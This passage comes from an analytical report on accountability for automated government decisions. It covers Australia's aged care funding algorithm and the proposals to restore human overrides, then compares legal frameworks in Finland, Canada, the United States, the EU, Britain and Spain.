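In June 2026 Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a bill to restore the override. The Greens and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored it. According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would let assessors overturn a result that understated a person's needs or priority, require more transparent decision notices, and allow anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 to have a backdated reassessment.

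The Senate passed the bill on 2 July, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The governing Labor Party opposed it, and Mr Rae promised a mechanism of his own, according to Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026). The bill also needs the agreement of the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. In August the Senate went further and backed a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool, though such a motion does not change the law.

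The bill had not become law by late November, when a Senate committee recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms (Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026)). In its interim report, the committee called for immediate legislation and linked flawed scoring to delays and premature admissions to hospitals and care homes, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

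The proposals differ in who could change a result, and for whom:

| Proposal | Who could depart from the tool | In which cases | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senate bill | The assessor | The tool has understated need or priority | Passed by the Senate, not law |
| Ombudsman | The delegate | The result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests | The department has "noted" the recommendation |
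| Government | A separate review route | Exceptional circumstances | Expected to begin in January 2027 |

The bill would let assessors correct only results that are too low, so it would create the upward pressure on spending that worries the government. The Ombudsman's wording would also let a delegate reduce a level that was clinically too high, although few delegates would be eager to do so.

The government's route would cost least and disturb the formula least. It could work well for a patient with a rare combination of illnesses that the designers never considered. But if the formula is slightly too low for everyone with Parkinson's disease, no single patient's circumstances are exceptional, so a reviewer could turn each of them away. That fault would fall to the independent review of the classification and priority systems, which the government has also announced and which is due to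 report in the first half of 2027.

### Process, ownership or the rule

Some complaints concern process errors. An assessor can enter a wrong answer, and the software could depart from the criteria in the Rules. Outsiders cannot easily rule out a software error, because the equations for compounding factors are not in the Rules. A court might reasonably ask what legal authority those equations have.

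Correct data and code would not help the man with Parkinson's disease, though, because the law defines his proper level by the criteria the tool applies. An assessor could object on clinical grounds that level 3 is too low for him, but the result may still be legally correct.

Nobody is really accountable for his level, either. The delegate signs the decision but can't choose another level, and a reviewer apparently can't either if the facts are right. The officials who maintain the formula could change it for everybody, but they have no duty to justify his result to him. The assessor's visit is well worth keeping, judged by what people would lose without it, because she learns things about him that no database holds. The delegate's signature on the level adds much less. What the assessor learns is also the best answer to Senator Pocock, who asked officials what assessors were for if they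 could not override the tool.

The government is responsible for the rule itself. It chose to remove the override, and a minister has defended that choice in Parliament, so this is not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. The main fault seems to be that choice. A legislature can reasonably let a formula decide some questions, such as how much income tax a person owes. But wages are easier to establish than a need for care, and nobody had shown that this formula could work without clinicians correcting it.

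The Ombudsman's proposal would fix the ownership problem most directly, because the official who signs the decision could also change it and would have to defend it. It might not make the results more accurate. The experiments with recruiters and caseworkers give little reason to assume that people will override software in the right cases, although an assessor who has spent an hour in someone's home knows much more than the participants did. The department could test whether overrides improve accuracy by having a second clinician reassess a random sample of applicants, including some whose delegates had accepted the tool's level, without telling the clinician what the tool or the delegate had decided.

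The department could also use recorded overrides to find where its formula goes wrong. If delegates in different states kept raising the level for people with motor neurone disease, the department could adjust the equations for everyone with the condition. Under the present rules, an assessor who is sure that a result is too low is strongly tempted to go back and overstate the person's frailty. The tool would then give the level the assessor wanted, but the department would have a false record of what a person at that level can do, and it plans to use assessment results to refine the algorithm.

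## Laws that assign an automated decision to a person or office

The delegate who signs an older Australian's funding level is legally the decision-maker but cannot change the decision. Finland, Canada, the United States, the European Union and Britain have written rules that could make someone better able to act on automated decisions responsible for them. The rules differ mainly in whether they require someone to keep some decisions from being automated, assess a system before launch, monitor it in use, or reconsider a result on request. Spain has long had a different rule for all public services, under which the state pays for harm without anyone having to prove fault.

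| What somebody must do | Who must answer | What they must know or be able to change | Who checks | What follows a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automate only rule-bound decisions (Finland) | The officials responsible for the process | Which cases need individual assessment, and how to correct the process | An official on review, then the courts | A new decision; officials can face damages or prosecution |
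| Match human involvement to impact (Canada) | Usually the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme | The system's likely effects, before launch | Expert reviewers, and the Treasury Board for the riskiest systems | Measures within government |
| Follow minimum practices (United States) | The agency and its chief AI officer | Test results and risks, and whether to keep the system | The White House budget office | The agency must stop using the system or obtain a waiver |
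| Appoint a competent overseer (European Union) | The agency, through people it chooses | The system's limits, and how to disregard or stop it | National regulators | Orders, and fines if national law allows them against public bodies |
| Reopen a decision on request (United Kingdom) | The organization | The reviewer must be able to change the result | The data protection regulator | Enforcement notices, fines and compensation claims |
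| Pay without proof of fault (Spain) | The public administration | Nothing in particular | The courts | Compensation |

### Automating only what the rules already settle

The Finnish Parliament approved general legislation on automated decisions in February 2023. The legislation took effect that May, with 18 months for existing systems to comply, according to *Automated decision-making*, a guide by the pension insurer Varma. An authority may automate only decisions that need no individual consideration. At Traficom, the transport and communications agency, an official decides any case that needs separate investigation, and the automated decisions do not use AI that learns.

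Hirvonen (2023), a legal researcher writing before the bill passed, noted that it also allowed automation if officials had exercised their discretion in advance. They might decide, for example, that an application up to a week late counts as on time if the applicant was in hospital. This makes the Finnish rule broader than Germany's section 35a. It also raises the problem the Italian judges faced, because officials can't decide in advance how to treat circumstances they didn't foresee. Finland sends unsuitable cases to a human, which works as long as the program can identify them.

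Section 118 of Finland's constitution makes officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of what they do, and anyone they unlawfully harm can seek their prosecution as well as damages. This assumes that an official did something, so the 2023 legislation concentrates on the people who run the automated process. The authority must document who is responsible for the process and formally decide to put it into use. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* describes a separate decision for each kind of matter, setting out the grounds and the laws that apply. PRH, the patent and registration office, publishes its own decisions of this kind.

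People can ask for a review of an automated refusal. At Finnish Customs, a computer may decide the review if it gives the customer everything she asked for, but an official issues any adverse result. This division is sensible because customers who get what they want do not have to wait for a human.

The Finnish rules have a large gap, however, because PRH does not count a decision as automated if software drafts it and an officer approves it. If an officer approved sixty drafts in ten minutes, the 2023 rules would therefore not cover those decisions, although she would still be personally answerable for them.

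### Deciding before launch how much human is needed

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids that gap by covering systems that assist an officer as well as those that decide alone, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The main duties fall on the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, or another senior official named by the head of the department, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive*. Before the department produces the system, this official must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels.

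At levels I and II, where the effects are modest and reversible, the computer may decide alone. At levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and difficult or impossible to reverse, a human must make the final decision. The Government of Canada's draft guide *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?* also requires a level IV system to have specific authority from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee.

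The level depends on a percentage score, with a new level roughly every 25 points. A department with strong enough safeguards, such as consultation and checks on its data, can reduce its score by 15%. A system that scored 58% would then fall to about 49%, from level III to level II, and a human would no longer have to make the final decision. Letting safeguards replace a person's decision in each case may be reasonable for a system that makes few mistakes, but much less so for a claimant whose circumstances the designers never considered.

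The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* tells officials who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This makes a poorly understood system look safer on questions about risk, but less safe on questions about safeguards, where a low score earns less credit.

Amendments to the directive in June 2025 strengthened senior-level accountability, testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. But the directive is an internal policy, so a claimant who is refused normally cannot sue just because the assistant deputy minister skipped the assessment.

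Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for American federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect. An agency must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight and, where appropriate, a timely human review or appeal. The impact assessment must record who accepted the risk. Agencies had a year to comply, and an agency must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

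Switching the system off is a stronger consequence than any in the Canadian directive, but the official who can waive the rules works for the agency that wants to use the system. The memorandum also applies only to federal agencies, so it would not have covered Michigan's fraud findings, Idaho's care budgets or Houston's teacher scores.

### An overseer who may refuse the output

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the agency that uses it. Systems that help public bodies decide who gets essential benefits are generally high-risk. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too heavily, and disregard its output or stop it. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority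 and support they need. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's part in it and the main elements of the decision.

Most of this is not yet in force. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and under the new *Article 113* the rules on high-risk systems of this kind now apply from 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also weakens a separate training duty. An agency previously had to ensure that its staff had sufficient knowledge of AI, but now only has to take measures to support that knowledge.

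Article 86 is in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies those systems has been postponed. An agency could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027. In the meantime, a claimant may do better to rely on the right to an explanation under data protection law, which the *Dun & Bradstreet* case has clarified.

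The EU AI Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules people have written. It would almost certainly exclude Robodebt's averaging and the universal credit calculator. Finland, an EU member, will have one law that suits coded rules and another that covers learning systems, with little overlap. The European rules alone would not cover the kind of software that has done much of the harm.

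### A human after the event

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires an organization that makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement to tell her about it and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This duty falls on the "controller", the organization that decides how and why to use her data. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, distinguishes the controller from a "processor", an outside company that handles data on the controller's behalf. A council therefore cannot meet this duty by referring her to its software supplier.

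The Act loosened the earlier restrictions. When it was still a bill, Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* objected that it would remove Article 22's protection against solely automated decisions. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits.

Whether a decision counts as automated depends on what counts as meaningful human involvement. Stevens & Bolton, a law firm, reports that the regulator's draft guidance requires a person with real authority who understands the basis of the output and can override it, so rubber-stamping is not enough. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026) reports that regulations in effect since May 2026 also require the regulator to prepare a statutory code of practice. Under the draft guidance, the decisions of the official with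 sixty letters to sign would still count as automated, and the claimants would keep their safeguards. But a department that regards its calculations as mere "processing steps" may not tell claimants about those safeguards.

A right of this kind takes little staff time, because officials review only the cases of people who ask. But it helps only those people. A reviewer can correct one award, but the right does not require her to look for others with the same mistake.

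### Paying without finding fault

Spanish law requires the administration to compensate people for harm caused by the "normal or abnormal" working of public services, except in force majeure. A claimant must show that the service caused her a real loss that she had no legal duty to bear. She does not have to show that anyone was careless. This suits automated decisions, because proving negligence would require evidence about code and testing that only the agency and its contractor hold.

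A wrong decision does not automatically entitle a person to compensation. A court may annul a refusal without awarding any, and people can disagree about which losses the person must bear. The administration also does not have to say how the mistake happened, so the person may be compensated without an explanation.

Under Spanish law, the administration compensates the victim and is supposed to recover the money from officials who acted intentionally or with gross negligence, though in practice it seldom does. The usual objection is that taxpayers pay and officials learn nothing. The arrangement is still a good one, because victims can be compensated without anyone having to find a culprit, and officials do not face ruin for honest mistakes.

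Claims against suppliers are less promising. New EU rules on defective products, which cover software sold after 9 December 2026, make manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for unpaid benefits.

### One refusal under three designs

A woman sells her car and then applies for help with her rent. The law doesn't count one-off sales as income, but the agency's program treats the money as monthly income and rejects her application. A contractor wrote the faulty code, and nobody at the agency tested it.

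| | Finland | Canada | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can grant her the benefit? | An official who reviews the refusal | At level II, an official who reviews it; at level III, an official should have made the decision to begin with | A reviewer at the department, if she asks for one |
| Who must explain the refusal? | The authority | The department; the assistant deputy minister must see that it does | The department |
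| Who must answer for the untested code? | The officials responsible for the process | The assistant deputy minister | The department as a whole |
| What could happen to them? | Damages or prosecution if they broke the law | Measures by the department or Treasury Board | Action by the regulator, or a claim for compensation |

In each country, someone can correct the decision in her case. The countries differ more in how they treat the next person who sells a car. Finland and Canada both make someone responsible for the program, so a complaint about one refusal can be passed to them. Under the British Act, the department could grant her the money and leave the code unchanged until the next complaint. That would be unwise, because a court could still find the other refusals unlawful, but no particular official is responsible for preventing them.

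The table omits the contractor because she has no dealings with it, but the agency can pursue the contractor under their contract. If she lost her flat while waiting, her claim for that loss would be simplest under Spain's approach, because she would have to prove only that the refusal caused it.

### The official as scapegoat

Naming an official can also cause serious problems. She may be responsible for a system whose code belongs to a contractor and whose testing budget someone else cut. A new assistant deputy minister inherits whatever her predecessor approved. Elish's account of misplaced blame applies to such an official, and a law that makes her responsible for the decision without giving her power over it gives that misplaced blame legal force. It may also make her timid, so that she turns down useful software or orders paperwork only to protect herself.

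Choosing someone more senior reduces this risk. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, advises that a law allowing automated decisions must nominate a person "by position or title" with ultimate responsibility. This is usually the minister or the head of the agency, and the law then treats the computer's decision as theirs. An agency head has the power to stop a system and is a poor scapegoat, because nobody believes that they handled the file. But because agency heads don't handle individual files, they may never learn that anything is wrong. The law already treated the 964 benefit cancellations as decisions by the head of Australia's employment department, and that did not prevent any of them.

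*Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, by the Australian independent MP Kate Chaney (2026), proposes that one person be accountable for how a system works, and that for high-risk uses a human also check individual decisions and be able to override them. Separating these jobs protects the caseworker from having to answer for the code. The EU's requirement that overseers have authority and support serves the same purpose.

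Under British banking regulation, senior managers have written statements of their responsibilities. To punish a manager for a breach in her area, the regulator must prove that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In a public agency, the same rule would protect an official who asked for legal advice, ordered tests and recommended a pause that her superiors refused. It would also remove an incentive that Robodebt exposed, which was to avoid asking for legal advice.

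The risk of scapegoating is a good reason to hold people responsible only for what they have the power to control, but it only weakly supports leaving the responsible person unnamed. In Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal, senior people could have stopped the harm, and few of them faced serious consequences for failing to do so.

### What auditors have found

Auditors have tested few of these rules, and agencies have often failed even the simpler checks. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that only three met all its basic requirements. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that only five of 20 federal agencies had supplied complete information in the lists of AI systems required by earlier rules. An agency without a complete list of its systems is unlikely to have a responsible person for each one.

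In Australia, at least 23 government agencies were using automated decisions, but only four explicitly disclosed this on their websites, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). Chaney's policy paper also cites research suggesting that some agencies do not comply with the federal policy on AI.

These checks establish whether documents exist and systems meet a standard, but they provide little evidence of whether a named official has ever stopped a bad system or changed a wrong result. An auditor could find out by asking each official when she last did either, what prompted it and how long it took.

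### Australia's unfinished framework

The Robodebt royal commission made two recommendations on automation in July 2023. Recommendation 17.1 was that the government consider legislating for "a consistent legal framework in which automation in government services can operate", as Kate Chaney MP's *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) quotes it. It also covered explanations, review and access to algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 was that the government consider giving a new or existing body power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness, bias and ease of use. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later invoked both recommendations against the aged care tool.

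Chaney told Parliament that the government had accepted both but had not implemented either, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The word "consider" has made the delay easier to defend, because the government can claim to be considering them while it is still consulting.

In July 2026 Australian ministers announced that the Attorney-General would develop a framework to "better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* gave no date for the framework and did not describe its contents. Fraser, a legal academic at Queensland University of Technology, treated the announcement as a renewed commitment to a recommendation the royal commission had made three years earlier.

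Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a parliamentary tracking page with a machine-written summary, lists its main measures:

- a general bar on automating discretionary judgements, with exceptions
- a risk assessment before an agency automates significant decisions
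- notice and a meaningful explanation for the people affected
- a human power to override high-risk systems
- a public register, with reviews and audits by the Commonwealth Ombudsman

The bill combines Finland's limit on discretion with Canada's scaling of requirements to risk, and adds an outside auditor. It would regulate automation that other laws authorize, without authorizing any itself. Chaney moved its second reading on the day she introduced it, but the government is unlikely to support it while it works on its own framework.

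Broader coverage is one clear advantage over current policy. Australian agencies must already designate accountable officials for their uses of AI, but Chaney points out that the policy does not cover other software. Most automated decisions come from programs that follow fixed rules, including the programs used for Robodebt and aged care funding.

Past failures suggest which parts of the bill would do the most good. The 964 cancellations were already unlawful, so another prohibition would have added little by itself. A risk assessment might have made someone compare the software with the amended statute, but only if the amendment had triggered a new assessment. Chaney attributes Robodebt's failure to a lack of proper independent oversight, but the Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and officials misled him. An auditor therefore needs to obtain legal advice and test results directly, rather than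 rely on a department's account of them.

Her evidence of public support is weaker. More than 80% of the 761 constituents who answered her survey were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, but people who respond to an MP's survey on this subject are probably more worried than most.

In August 2026, Parliament extended automation by passing a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people (Weisenberger, 2026, *Robodebt encore?*). The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) had warned in June that the bill would let a computer decide a person's support needs and funding, decisions that call for human judgement. The bill required guidance on automation without specifying its content, and it removed the usual internal review of automated decisions by a more senior officer.

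From 10 December 2026, organizations must also state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make using personal information (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). A disabled person who reads the policy may learn that software sets funding levels, but not why she received the amount she did. Under the NDIS plans, as Chaney described them in March, even the independent tribunal could only order a new assessment and have the answers entered into the program again. A person could win her appeal without reaching anyone allowed to decide her funding.
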